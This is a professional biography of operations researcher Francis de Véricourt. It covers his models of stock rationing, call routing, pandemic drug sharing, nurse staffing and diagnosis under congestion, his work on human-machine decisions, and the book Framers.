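# Francis de Véricourt: a professional biography

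## Training in France and the first years at Duke, 1996 to 2007

Francis de Véricourt is a French operations researcher and Professor of Management Science at ESMT Berlin, a business school. According to his ESMT Berlin profile, *Francis de Véricourt*, he also holds the Joachim Faber Chair in Business and Technology and is the founding academic director of the school's Institute for Deep Tech Innovation. He first researched the mathematics of production and inventory, then call centres and hospitals, and in recent years has studied how people make decisions with the help of machines.

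### Some basic ideas

Operations research uses mathematical models to decide how to run systems such as factories, hospitals and call centres. A typical model has a decision maker, a set of possible actions, some randomness (such as when orders arrive or how long repairs take) and a cost to minimise. A full solution lists the best action for every possible situation, but for most systems that list is too long to manage. Researchers therefore try to prove that the best rule has a simple form. One such form, which recurs in de Véricourt's work, is the threshold policy, in which the action changes once some quantity crosses a set level. For example, a shopkeeper might reorder whenever fewer than five boxes remain. Once researchers have proved that a rule of this kind is best, the shopkeeper only needs to find the right reorder level.

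The quantity can also be a belief, meaning the probability that a decision maker gives to something unknown. Take a medical condition that affects 2% of the people who come in for a test. That 2% is the base rate, the frequency of the condition before any testing. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of true cases) and a specificity of 95% (it correctly clears 95% of non-cases). Of 1,000 people, 20 have the condition, and the test flags 18 of them. Of the other 980 it clears 931 and wrongly flags 49. So 67 people get a positive result and only 18 of them, or 27%, have the condition. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in general form:

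P(condition | positive) = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With these numbers, the result is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 0.27. A doctor who started with a belief of 2% should move to 27%, well below the 90% that the sensitivity might suggest. A second positive result raises the belief to 87% if its errors are independent of the first test's. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the belief passes 50% therefore needs two positive results. In a clinic where the base rate is 10%, one positive result raises the belief to 67%, so the same doctor, using the same test and threshold, orders the biopsy after the first positive result.

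### From Grenoble to Duke

De Véricourt earned his engineering degree in 1996 at ENSIMAG, the school of computer science and applied mathematics in Grenoble. He did his military service in 1996 and 1997 as a scientist at the French army's energy supply centre, according to the curriculum vitae from ESMT Berlin. He then studied for a doctorate in the computer science laboratory of Université Paris VI (Pierre et Marie Curie) on a merit scholarship from the French government. His 2000 thesis was on stochastic decision models (models that include chance) for multi-product production systems.

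He spent part of 2000 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as a postdoctoral researcher according to his curriculum vitae and as a "visiting researcher" according to a shorter biography, INSEAD Knowledge's *Francis de Véricourt*. In 2001 he managed projects in decision support and optimization in the research department of Bouygues Telecom, a telephone company in Paris. That same year he joined the Fuqua School of Business at Duke University in North Carolina, where he stayed until 2007, first as assistant and then as associate professor.

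### Who gets the last units on the shelf?

De Véricourt's early papers are about make-to-stock production, in which a factory produces goods ahead of demand and sells them from stock. Holding stock costs money, and so does running out, because customers then have to wait. He wrote the main papers of this period with Fikri Karaesmen and Yves Dallery, who were both at École Centrale Paris when the work began.

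The first of them, *Dynamic Scheduling in a Make-to-Stock System* (De Véricourt, Karaesmen and Dallery, 2000), examines which of two products a single machine should make at any moment. It finds the best rule for only some combinations of the two stock levels, hence the "partial characterization" of the subtitle. Within that region, the rule is simple enough to serve as the basis for practical rules of thumb, and it justified some that other researchers had proposed without proof. A first version appeared as a laboratory report in June 1998, while De Véricourt was still a doctoral student.

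In their next two papers, the three studied one product with several classes of customer instead of two products. A single facility makes the product, and a day's delay costs more for some classes than for others. For example, hospitals might need a spare part to repair a broken scanner, while dealers order the same part to restock their shelves. The manager has to decide when to produce, and whether to fill a dealer's order now or keep the unit for a hospital that may need it later.

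De Véricourt, Karaesmen and Dallery (2002), in *Optimal Stock Allocation for a Capacitated Supply System*, proved that the best rule is a set of thresholds. They used dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each state from the value of the states that may follow. Abouee-Mehrizi, Balcıoğlu and Baron (2011), in *Strategies for a Centralized Single Product ... Queue*, give the rule in full and call it multilevel rationing. The machine stops when the stock reaches a production target. Every class except the most costly has a reserve level and gets units only while the stock is above that level.

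With two classes, urgent and ordinary, a target of 10 and a reserve level of 3, the rule works as follows.

- With 4 to 10 units on the shelf, everyone gets served in order of arrival. At 10 the machine stops.
- With 1 to 3 units, only urgent customers get one. Ordinary customers wait, even though there are units in plain view.
- If the stock is at 2 and the machine finishes a unit, that unit goes on the shelf and brings the stock back to 3, although an ordinary customer may be waiting for it. The next unit makes 4, which frees one for the ordinary customer, and the stock returns to 3.
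- With an empty shelf, a finished unit goes to a waiting urgent customer if there is one.

The best size for the reserve depends on the costs. Suppose that holding a unit costs €1 a day, that a day's delay costs €4 on an ordinary order and €49 on an urgent one, and that urgent orders take up half of the machine's capacity and ordinary orders another 30%. A reserve unit costs 1 + 4 = €5 a day while it sits on the shelf and keeps an ordinary customer waiting. Once an urgent customer has taken it, an ordinary customer is waiting in place of an urgent one, which saves 49 − 4 = €45 a day. Keeping the unit in reserve therefore saves money if it is out with an urgent customer more than 5/(5 + 45), or 10%, of the time. During the periods when the stock is at or below the reserve level, the first reserve unit is out half of the time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, or 12.5%, while a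 fourth would be out only 6.25% of the time. The best reserve is therefore three units, and the best production target with these costs is 10.

In the same invented example, if the factory serves customers in order of arrival, its best target is 15 units, and holding and delay together cost about €15.70 a day. Under strict priority, the factory serves everyone while there is stock and puts urgent customers first only when the shelf is empty. The best target is then 12 units and the cost about €12.50. Adding the reserve lowers the cost to about €10.50, with less stock. The differences would be smaller if customers' delay costs were closer together. De Véricourt, Karaesmen and Dallery had compared these three rules in *Assessing the benefits of different stock-allocation policies ...* (2001) and found that rationing performed best. The 2002 proof is stronger because it shows that no other rule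 does better under the model's assumptions. It also extends a two-class result from Albert Ha's *Stock-rationing policy for a make-to-stock production system with two priority classes* (1997).

The model assumes that orders arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the machine makes one unit at a time, customers who find no stock wait rather than go elsewhere, and the cost of a delay grows in proportion to its length. The most questionable assumption is that production times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the expected time to completion stays the same however long the machine has been working on a unit. Real machines are rarely like that. If every unit takes close to an hour and the machine has been working on one for fifty minutes, the manager knows that it is nearly ready and can release a reserve unit. *A queueing approach to a multi class ...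 make-to-stock with backlog* proves that the rationing rule is not optimal in general when production times follow other distributions, and gives an extended rule that uses the number of waiting customers to estimate how much work remains on the current unit. De Véricourt had already returned to this assumption with Gayon and Karaesmen in *Stock rationing in a multi-class make-to-stock queue* (2009), where production passes through a series of stages and the manager can see how far along it is. They could describe the best rule completely only in a special case, where production runs without interruption and the factory can sell any excess on a salvage market.

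### Calls that come back

At Duke, de Véricourt's research shifted from factories to call centres. Calls can't be answered in advance and stored like finished goods, so the scarce resource is agents' time. De Véricourt worked on how to allocate it with Yong-Pin Zhou of the University of Washington. Their 2004 working paper, *Managing Response Time in a Call Routing Problem with Service Failure*, was published in *Operations Research* the following year. It starts with the example of a large European telecommunications company whose customers had to speak, on average, to more than three different agents before one of them solved the problem. De Véricourt and Zhou don't name the company. It could be Bouygues Telecom, where de Véricourt had a job, but this is only a guess.

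Routing software at the time was based mostly on agents' speed. De Véricourt and Zhou described each agent by two numbers, the rate µ at which the agent handles calls and the probability p that a call resolves the customer's problem. Customers whose problems remain unresolved call back and rejoin the queue. The aim is to minimize the average total time a customer spends getting a problem solved, including repeat calls. Routing therefore depends on the product pµ, the number of problems an agent resolves per hour. An agent who takes 12 calls an hour and resolves half of them resolves 6 problems an hour. A colleague who takes 8 calls an hour and resolves 90% of them resolves 7.2, and should get the call if both are free.

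Their main theorem is that a waiting call should always go to an agent from the group with the highest pµ, if one is free. The best policy is harder to determine when all of those agents are busy. For a centre with two agents, de Véricourt and Zhou proved that it is again a threshold policy, in which the weaker agent gets a call only when the queue is longer than a certain length. Suppose the better agent resolves 12 problems an hour and the weaker one 3. A single caller in the queue can expect to be done in about 10 minutes by waiting for the better agent, against 20 minutes with the weaker one, so the weaker agent should stay idle. With four callers in line, the last would need about 25 minutes if they all waited for the better agent, so it helps to use the weaker one. Other researchers had proved the threshold result for agents who always solve the problem at the first attempt, and de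 Véricourt and Zhou extended the proof to include customers who call back because their problem wasn't solved.

With more than two groups of agents, sending each call to the available agent with the highest pµ is not always best. De Véricourt and Zhou found an example with three groups, in which each agent in the second resolves 1.2 problems an hour and each agent in the third only 0.9. Agents in the third group handle 9 calls an hour but resolve only 10% of them. When the whole first group is busy, it is sometimes best to send the caller to the third group, because the caller will soon be back in the queue and may by then find a first-group agent free. De Véricourt and Zhou call such cases rare and extreme. They proved that routing by pµ is best whenever the groups below the first rank the same way on speed as on pµ, which covers agents who differ only in speed or only in skill.

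The paper estimates a company's gain with an example in which all agents take 20 calls an hour, but half of them resolve 90% of calls and the other half 50%. With random assignment, the centre needs 19 people over the day to keep the average wait under 3.25 minutes. With routing by pµ, it needs 16, and the paper suggests using the three spare places to train the weaker agents. The calculation uses scaled-down call volumes from a financial services company and assumes that staff take no breaks. A centre that already sends calls to its better agents would gain less than one that assigns them at random.

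The model also treats p and µ as fixed, which seems to me a bigger concern than the arithmetic, because agents respond to how they are paid. De Véricourt and Zhou note that centres which pay by the number of calls handled push agents to hang up before the problem is solved, and they recommend paying for calls resolved, but the agents in their model do not react to pay. They did test two other simplifications. The main model assumes that customers call back at once, but when de Véricourt and Zhou let them wait more than five hours on average, the rules still came within 1% of the best possible result in every case they tried. The model also gives a returning caller no benefit from reaching the same agent, and this simplification matters more. Where the better group's pµ is 50% higher, sending callers back to their original agent works better once familiarity speeds up each further attempt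 by about 4%.

In their review of earlier work, de Véricourt and Zhou compare the chance of a repeat call to the chance that a patient's health deteriorates after treatment, which researchers already used to measure how well a treatment works. A patient who comes back takes up capacity, just as a repeat caller does. De Véricourt's MBA electives at Duke included one on service operations and one on health care operations. In 2007, the year he left for Berlin, he became founding chair of the service section of his field's society for manufacturing and service operations.

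## Health-care operations at ESMT and INSEAD, 2007 to 2016

De Véricourt left Duke in 2007 to join ESMT Berlin as professor of management science and associate dean for research. From August 2010 to August 2013 he worked at INSEAD, a business school with campuses in Fontainebleau and Singapore, and then returned to Berlin. According to his profile at the Berlin School of Economics, he was on leave from ESMT during this time. Shorter biographies can suggest that he joined INSEAD before ESMT. His INSEAD Knowledge biography, for example, introduces him as a professor at ESMT who was "previously" at INSEAD, and mentions his earlier years in Berlin only after that.

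At INSEAD he held the Paul Dubrule chair in sustainable development. His curriculum vitae lists an elective on sustainability from this time, and teaching cases on DHL Express in Asia and the solar-energy company Solairedirect. He continued to work on the subject after his return, with two papers in 2016 on subsidies for renewable energy and on environmental disclosure. His best-known models of these years, however, are about health care. He wrote the three main papers with colleagues at Duke, and they list his affiliation in Berlin (2009), Singapore (2011) and Fontainebleau (2013).

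### Would a selfish country give its drugs away?

Antiviral drugs can protect people who have not yet caught influenza, but countries keep their own stockpiles, and a pandemic may start in a country that has none. In *Selfish Drug Allocation for Containing an International Influenza Pandemic at the Onset* (2009), Peng Sun, Liu Yang and de Véricourt asked how governments would use their stockpiles if each cared only about its own population. Sun was a professor at Duke and Yang a doctoral student. The model is one of two in Yang's dissertation, *Application of Game Theory Analysis in Epidemiology and Service Management* (2010), which Sun and de Véricourt supervised.

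The disease spreads according to a Reed-Frost model, in which every infected person has the same small chance of infecting each susceptible person in each time step. If there are 20 infected people, 1,000 susceptible people and a 0.2% chance of infection for each pair, a susceptible person escapes infection in the first step with probability 0.998²⁰, or about 96%. About 39 people therefore catch the virus in the first step, and they infect about 72 more in the second. If a drug halved the chance for each pair, about 20 people would catch the virus in the first step and 19 in the second, so the outbreak would stop growing. Sun and his co-authors apply this model to several countries at once, and treat the number of initial infections, the spread and the drug's efficacy as uncertain.

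Suppose an outbreak starts in country A, which has no drugs, and its neighbours B and C each hold half the drugs needed to contain it. In this example, with invented numbers, B and C each expect 1,000 infections at home if both keep their drugs and 400 if both give them to A. If only one gives, the outbreak slows but still spreads, and the giver, now unprotected, expects 1,100 infections while the other expects 800. B should give if C gives, since 400 is better than 800, and keep if C keeps, since 1,000 is better than 1,100. The same is true for C, so both giving and both keeping are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone.

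Sun and colleagues proved that the game is "supermodular" when infections between countries are unlikely. One country's donation then makes it more worthwhile for another to donate, according to a Duke press release in Medical Xpress, *Sharing Scarce Flu Vaccine May Be Best* (2009). The game then has at least one equilibrium, and exactly one is Pareto optimal among the equilibria, meaning that no other equilibrium would make a country better off without making another worse off. In the example, both countries donate in that equilibrium. The game does not guarantee that they will reach it, which is an argument for coordination by a body such as the World Health Organization.

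Under some conditions, the allocation that minimises infections worldwide leaves every country at least as well off as it would be if each acted alone, so all of them have reason to agree to it. When those conditions do not hold, minimising the worldwide total means more infections in some countries than if each acted alone. Their governments have reason to refuse, and the model includes no way to make them comply.

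The proofs cover only the first two steps of the epidemic. The paper's numerical studies, described as preliminary, suggest that the findings hold for longer periods. The press release also applies the result too broadly, extending it to the H1N1 vaccine that manufacturers hoped to deliver in October 2009. The paper is about antiviral drugs at the onset of a pandemic, but by that autumn H1N1 had already spread around the world.

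De Véricourt returned to epidemics during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Informing the public about a pandemic* (*Management Science*, 2021), which he wrote with H. Gurkan and S. Wang, deals with public communication rather than the supply of drugs. A year earlier, he had published a related paper with Wang and Saed Alizamir on how to warn people about recurring risks.

### How many nurses does a ward need?

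In 1999 California passed Bill AB 394, which limits the number of patients per nurse. Hospitals had to comply from January 2004, according to The Century Foundation's *five things to know about nurse to patient ratios in hospitals*. Intensive care units, for instance, must have at least one nurse for every two patients. The law directly prompted de Véricourt and Otis Jennings, who was at Duke, to ask in *Nurse-to-patient ratios in hospital staffing* (2008) whether a fixed ratio gives patients the same quality of care in small and large units. The two had just published a more general model of services with a fixed membership.

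De Véricourt and Jennings published the final version of *Nurse Staffing in Medical Units* in 2011. They model a ward as a closed queue, in which a fixed number of patients alternate between needing a nurse and not needing one. The more patients are already waiting, the fewer are left to call for a nurse, whereas a call centre gets new calls however long its queue is. They measure quality by the probability of excessive delay, which is how often a patient waits longer than a set time for a nurse.

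Suppose that patients need a nurse for ten minutes at a time, on average, and then need nothing for thirty. Each takes up a quarter of a nurse's time, which suggests a ratio of one nurse to four patients. At that ratio, the share of requests that wait longer than ten minutes in the model falls from 37% in a unit with four patients to 28% with eight, 15% with twenty and 6% with forty. In a large unit, one patient's busy spell tends to coincide with another's quiet one, and any free nurse can step in. To keep the share at or below 10%, a unit with eight patients needs a third nurse, while a unit with sixty could manage with 14 nurses instead of the 15 that the ratio gives.

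De Véricourt and Jennings therefore recommend a "square root rule". For n patients who each need a nurse for a fraction r of the time, the number of nurses is

s = rn + β√n

where β depends on how much delay the hospital accepts. The adjustment grows more slowly than the unit, so a ward four times as large needs only twice the margin. If the hospital accepts a fairly long wait, the base ratio changes too. A patient who waits ten minutes before each visit needs a nurse for ten minutes out of every fifty instead of every forty, so a very large unit could get close to one nurse for five patients.

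Slides from a seminar at the Technion in Israel, *Nurse-to-Patient Ratios in Hospital staffing*, list the main assumptions: all patients are alike, their number stays constant, and any nurse can help any patient. De Véricourt and Jennings found that their results held up in simulations where patients differed in acuity or needed more care the longer they had waited. *Identifying good nursing levels* (2011), a separate paper, lets the number of occupied beds vary and likewise finds that inflexible ratios can leave units with too few nurses or too many.

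The assumption that nurses share work seems the most fragile. If each nurse on the forty-patient ward cares only for their own four patients, the ward works as ten small units, and 37% of requests wait too long instead of 6%. How much a large ward can save therefore depends on how its nurses divide the work, not just on how many nurses it has.

The model also compares ratios with a better rule rather than with no rule. In *How do hospitals respond to input regulation*, Raja estimated that California's minimum ratios added 58 minutes of nursing time per patient day in general care and raised the wage bill per patient day by 9%. A crude rule can thus add a lot of care even if it distributes that care badly, and compliance is easy to check. Oregon now has staffing requirements too, according to *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy*, an article from AFT, a union that campaigns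 for them.

### One more test, while others wait

Unlike the nurses in that model, a doctor who can order another test decides how long a visit lasts, and a longer visit keeps other patients waiting. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) studied when the doctor should stop testing. Patients arrive at random and are of one of two types, such as sick or healthy. The doctor runs imperfect tests one after another, using Bayes' rule to update the belief about the patient's type after each result, then makes a diagnosis and calls in the next patient.

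In a simplified example, half of all patients are sick, and a test is right 80% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Each test makes everyone present, including the patient, wait 12 minutes. A wrong diagnosis of either kind counts as much as ten hours of one person's waiting. One positive result raises the probability that the patient is sick from 50% to 80%, a second raises it to 94% and a third to 98%. A negative result cancels a positive one. If the number of people present stays the same throughout the visit, the best rule is as follows.

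- With only the patient there, keep testing until the belief reaches 98% or 2%.
- With two or three people, stop at 94% or 6%.
- With four to 14 people, stop at 80% or 20%, which means after a single test.
- With 15 or more, don't test at all.

Under this threshold policy, the doctor keeps testing as long as the belief lies between two thresholds, a range Alizamir and colleagues call the search interval. In their model, new patients keep arriving during the tests, so the doctor must also consider that the queue may grow. They found that the best rule still uses two thresholds, and that the interval should shrink as congestion increases. The interval also depends on how many tests the patient has already had and, under some additional conditions, shrinks with each one.

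Congestion makes the doctor's stopping thresholds depend on the base rate, which otherwise affects only the starting belief, as in the biopsy example. The search interval is narrowest when the base rate is close to the belief at which the doctor would be indifferent between the two diagnoses, which is 50% in the example. This is probably because the people in the queue come from the same population as the current patient. If the two diagnoses are about equally likely, each person will probably need several tests, so the queue will move slowly and each minute spent on the current patient does more harm. If two clinics have the same test and equally long queues, doctors at the one where diagnoses are initially more uncertain should therefore accept less certainty about each patient.

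Congestion can even justify a diagnosis that contradicts the test results. Suppose that only about 6% of patients are sick, and that one patient is alone with the doctor. Because 6% lies between 2% and 98%, the doctor runs a test. It comes back positive and raises the estimated chance of illness to 20%. Meanwhile, three more people have arrived, and with four people present the doctor should stop testing at 20%. The patient goes home diagnosed as healthy, although the only test was positive. If no one else had arrived, the doctor would have tested again, because 20% is more uncertain than the 6% that justified the first test.

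The calculation requires someone to decide how many hours of waiting are as bad as one wrong diagnosis. Ten hours might be reasonable for a sprained ankle, but hardly for a heart attack. With 15 people present and a base rate of 6%, the doctor in the example would send everyone home untested and miss every sick patient. A hospital that finds this unacceptable in effect considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm, and the thresholds would have to change accordingly. The paper was a finalist for the best paper award of *Management Science* in 2016.

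### Do people stop at the right time?

De Véricourt then tested the theory in the laboratory with Mirko Kremer of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management. An abstract for a seminar on this work, *Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments*, gives the example of a triage nurse who orders tests while other patients wait. In *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2023), participants managed a task of this kind. More information made a diagnosis more accurate but could take time, during which unattended cases piled up. Kremer and de Véricourt compared the participants' choices with the best rule in a formal model of sequential testing.

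Two parts of that rule may feel wrong to a conscientious person. The participant should diagnose without running any tests when the queue is long enough, and should sometimes diagnose before a test result arrives if the queue grows during the test.

Participants reacted too little to congestion. They stopped gathering information too early when few cases were waiting and more information would have caused little delay, and too late when many were waiting. A doctor in the example above, with a base rate of 50%, might always test until the belief reaches 94% or 6%. With an empty waiting room, this doctor would get 5.9% of diagnoses wrong, compared with 1.5% under the best rule. With ten people present, the same doctor would spend an average of 35 minutes per patient, when a single 12-minute test would be best.

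The participants made more diagnostic errors than under the best rule and also incurred higher congestion costs. A general instruction to be quicker, or to be more careful, would therefore reduce one problem and aggravate the other. Kremer and de Véricourt suggest several ways to correct the bias. Their paper's keywords include "task completion bias", the tendency to finish what one has started, which would fit the reluctance to abandon a test before its result arrives.

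Unlike a laboratory task, an emergency department has no known best answer. In *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2020) used data from over 350,000 emergency visits to study decisions to admit patients or send them home. They found that physicians make more errors when the department is congested. This doesn't necessarily mean that physicians manage congestion badly, since the best rule also accepts more errors when the queue is long. The department also had a clinical decision unit, a second stage before admission or discharge that the model leaves out.

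More recent evidence suggests that physicians do change their decisions under pressure. In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) found that the same physician admits 28% more patients of the same kind when the physician's cognitive load is in the top tenth than when it is in the bottom tenth. However, cognitive load differs from a queue, and a physician who admits a doubtful case passes the remaining tests on to the ward, which Kremer and de Véricourt's participants could not do.

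## How the comparison of humans and machines entered the work, 2016 to 2021

The doctors in de Véricourt's diagnosis models order tests and read the results without advice from a computer. Around 2016, he began to speak and teach about decisions in which a computer advises people or decides for them. His first research paper on the subject followed in 2020.

### Panels, small grants and a new centre

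In June 2016 de Véricourt was a discussant on the panel "Big Data and Analytics" at ESMT's Annual Forum for business leaders and politicians, according to his curriculum vitae from ESMT Berlin. The forum's theme was digitalization, and Gieseking's press release *2016 ESMT Annual Forum on digitalization stresses importance of cybersecurity* (2016) reported a "big shift from experience-based to data-driven managerial decision making". In 2018 his panel was called "Managing complexity in the age of the machine". That year's programme included the effects of robotics and artificial intelligence on traditional industries, according to Euronews' *Watch the ESMT Annual Forum 2018 live* (2018).

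Also in 2018, he wrote a teaching case, *DeepMind's AlphaGo: The age of the machine?* DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought, built the AlphaGo program to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one while tens of millions watched online (Taylor, 2016, *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*).

De Véricourt's first grant for research on AI came in 2019, when the Ernst & Young Research Fund gave €8,500 for a project titled "Does interacting with AI affect the mental mindset of decision makers?" In 2021 a foundation, the Peter Curtius Stiftung, gave €13,650 for a similar project on machine-based prescriptions. He shared the lead on both. Meanwhile he had €136,160 from the German Research Foundation to study audits in supply chains, about six times as much as the two AI grants together. His journal articles of 2018 and 2019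 were about financing production capacity and about maintenance contracts for medical equipment, so he was adding AI to his older subjects. Both AI projects asked how a machine changes the thinking of the person who uses it, rather than whether it outperforms that person. An author note from Penguin Australia, *Francis de Vericourt*, likewise says he studies how machine learning affects the way people frame their decisions.

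His posts changed at about the same time. He was the first holder of ESMT's President's Chair, as Berlin Science Week notes, and kept it from 2019 to 2022. In 2019 he also joined the Society for Judgment and Decision Making and became department editor for analytics and big data at the journal *Service Science*. In 2020 he founded ESMT's Center for Decisions, Models and Data, which he directed until 2023 and which is now part of the Institute for Deep Tech Innovation. The research area that continues the center's work is based on the premise that models let people go beyond the available data "in ways that machines cannot", according to ESMT's page *Research on decisions, models, and data*. De Véricourt had made that argument in an interview a few months into the AI work.

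### The interview of January 2020

In *The data duels of decision making*, Coles (2020) asked de Véricourt about machines in medicine and management. He answered that the quality of a machine's output depends more on its data than on its algorithm. A program that learns from biased human decisions picks up the bias, and even its programmer doesn't know why it reaches a particular conclusion. He thought machine learning was working for medical diagnosis but not for treatment, and mentioned IBM's disappointing attempt to apply it to cancer.

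People can't process nearly as much data as machines, de Véricourt said, but they can build models of situations they have never met. His example was the Moon landing. Nobody had been there, so people had no first-hand data, but they succeeded on "almost our first attempt" because they had a model of how the universe works. A machine, he said, would have needed endless trial and error and would probably have killed billions of people in the process. He contrasted this with AlphaGo, which by his account won with "just" data and game simulations and had no underlying strategy that anyone could explain.

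AlphaGo is a poor example of a machine that has only data, because it also uses the rules of Go to search ahead. The title of DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, which the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) reproduces, mentions "deep neural networks and tree search". To choose a move, the program uses one neural network, first trained on games between strong human players, to pick out promising moves from the current position. It applies the rules to work out the position that each move would produce, does the same for the opponent's replies, and continues many moves deep. A second network, trained on games the program played against itself, estimates the chance of winning from the positions it reaches. The program passes these estimates back up the tree, spends more time on the moves that look best, and plays the one it has examined most often.

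After a few dozen moves, almost every Go position is new, so the program can't look up what happened last time. It can still use the rules to work out what would follow from a move. The rules are therefore a model in de Véricourt's own sense, since the program can use them to answer "what if?" questions about situations for which no data exist. He is right that the networks' judgments are hard to explain, but that is a separate question from whether the program has a model.

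A narrower version of his contrast is easier to defend. DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo its model, and the rules of Go are complete and never change, whereas the Apollo engineers had to work out for themselves which parts of physics and engineering mattered. But in November 2019, two months before the interview, DeepMind had presented MuZero, a program that learned its own model of Go and other games and used it to plan, without being given the rules. The Moon landing also involved more trial and error than he allowed. NASA's first six Ranger probes failed, and its uncrewed Surveyor craft began landing on the Moon and testing the surface in 1966, three years before anyone walked on it. Physics let the engineers calculate a flight that nobody had made, but they also collected first-hand data.

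His remarks about intuition are closer to his research. He said that good intuition requires quick and unambiguous feedback. An emergency doctor often sees straight away whether a treatment has worked, but a doctor elsewhere in the hospital who orders an X-ray for suspected pneumonia and goes home may never hear the result. Managers have a similar problem, because companies reward good outcomes without asking whether they came from good decisions or luck. Verification bias, a related kind of missing feedback, became the subject of a later paper.

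### Why would free information make anyone work harder?

While de Véricourt was giving interviews about people and machines, he was working on a mathematical model of the two together. His co-authors were Tamer Boyaci, also a professor at ESMT, and Caner Canyakmaz, then a postdoctoral fellow there. Boyaci presented an early version, titled *Man and Machine*, at Bilkent University in Ankara on Friday 31 January, probably in 2020. The working paper, *Human and machine*, came out in November 2020, and *Management Science* published the final version in 2024.

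The paper uses rational inattention, a theory in which people choose how much costly attention to spend and on what. The economist Christopher Sims developed it in work that the paper cites. A doctor with a free afternoon might read the whole file, while one with five minutes looks at whatever is most likely to change the diagnosis. The theory assumes that both make the best use of the attention they can afford. It usually measures attention by how much it reduces uncertainty, in bits. For a yes-or-no question with belief b, the uncertainty is

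H(b) = −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

This is 1 bit at a belief of 50% and zero when the answer is certain. If every correct diagnosis is worth v and every bit of attention costs c, the best plan is to study the patient until the belief reaches either a or 1 − a, where

a / (1 − a) = 2^(v/c)

When the belief is already beyond one of these limits, the doctor does best to diagnose at once. The rule has the same form as the one in de Véricourt's 2013 model of diagnosis, where the drawback of further testing came from the queue rather than the doctor's own effort.

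The machine in the paper supplies accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which takes no effort to read. Suppose a program checks scans for a certain mark and never makes a mistake. Every patient with the disease has the mark, but so do some healthy people. The doctor needs no more information if the mark is absent, because the patient is healthy, but if it is present, the doctor still has to find out whether the patient has the disease.

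In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 patients are sick, and the program finds the mark in 40, including all 20 sick ones. A hurried doctor has limits of 90% and 10%. An unhurried doctor, for whom attention takes about half as much effort, has limits of 99% and 1%. The theory gives the following results for these numbers.

| | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients diagnosed as sick | Total attention, in bits |
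|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried doctor alone | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Hurried doctor with machine | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| Unhurried doctor alone | 9.9 | 0.1 | 61 |
| Unhurried doctor with machine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 37 |

Without the machine, the hurried doctor starts from a belief of 2%, which is already below 10%, and sends everyone home without a closer look. The machine clears 960 patients but raises the belief to 50% for the other 40, which makes a closer look worthwhile. The doctor then catches 18 of the 20 sick patients but also diagnoses two healthy people as sick, a mistake the doctor could not make when diagnosing nobody. Total errors fall from 20 to 4, and effort rises from zero to 21 bits. For the unhurried doctor, who was already examining everybody, the machine saves effort.

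Boyaci and colleagues proved that the machine always improves overall accuracy. In the simplified version, this is because a doctor with belief b can expect to be right with a probability equal to the largest of a, b and 1 − b. This probability is constant for beliefs in the middle, where the doctor studies until reaching a, and rises towards 1 as b approaches 0 or 1. The machine's information raises the belief for some patients and lowers it for others, but leaves the average unchanged. Spreading beliefs out in this way can't reduce average accuracy, and increases it whenever some beliefs move far enough towards 0 or 1. The machine doesn't always reduce effort, because it can turn a case that looked settled into one the doctor has to study.

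According to the abstract of the published article, *Human and Machine*, decision makers exert extra effort using the machine when they are most constrained, such as by time pressure or multitasking. This is awkward for managers, who would most want to buy such a tool for overloaded staff. ESMT Berlin adds in its press release (2023) that when the machine tends to confirm what the person already expected, every type of error becomes rarer and effort also falls.

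The same press release says that if a disease is rare and time is short, a machine would lead to "more misdiagnosed patients". This contradicts the theorem about overall accuracy unless "misdiagnosed" refers only to healthy patients whom the doctor diagnoses as sick. The release also says the study used a machine-learning model to compare people with and without help, whereas the abstract describes a mathematical analysis of an idealised person and machine.

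The model idealises both the person and the machine. The person knows exactly what information the machine does and doesn't have, combines it with their own without error, and never trusts the machine too much or too little. The machine's reports are always correct. Effort and false alarms can rise even under these assumptions, which strengthens that result because it doesn't depend on anyone behaving foolishly. The result that accuracy always rises is weaker, however, because a real doctor might follow a mistaken machine.

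### *Framers*

In May 2021 Dutton published *Framers: Human Advantage in an Age of Technology and Turmoil*, which de Véricourt wrote with Kenneth Cukier, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger had written the 2013 bestseller *Big Data*, and the new book was partly about the limits of data.

In the book, a frame is a mental model that picks out what matters in a situation and leaves out the rest. In *Excerpt of Framers, a new book on the power of mental models*, Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt (2021) distinguish this from the "framing effect" of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which is a flaw in reasoning. In one example, 93% of students registered early when the organisers called the higher late fee a penalty, but only 67% did when they called the lower early fee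 a discount. People can use framing in the book's sense deliberately, to come up with better options before they choose.

Framing has three ingredients, which are causality, counterfactuals and constraints. One example in the excerpt is the question of where to build a wind park, or whether to build a solar farm instead. A planner needs some idea of what makes a site produce power, has to imagine how sites with no turbines yet would perform, and should rule out options that the budget or the law makes impossible. If the frame itself is the problem, the planner can switch to another familiar one or, more rarely, invent a new one. A different frame might lead the planner to consider whether the town should use less electricity and build nothing. The book also argues for diversity of opinion, on the grounds that people who all use the same frame will miss the same options.

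Cukier and colleagues make a stronger claim about machines than this practical advice requires. They call framing a "unique human ability" and write that no amount of data and processing power could have turned the Wright brothers' bicycle parts into the idea of an airplane.

Most reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews (2021) called it an "appealing pop-science guide to creativity", and the *Financial Times* listed it among the best business books of 2021. Morgan's review in *The Psychologist*, *In the frame?* (2022), recommended it, if only for its three-page guide to working with frames. *The Economist* also praised it, but Cukier was a senior editor there when the book came out. Wilkinson describes him as deputy executive editor.

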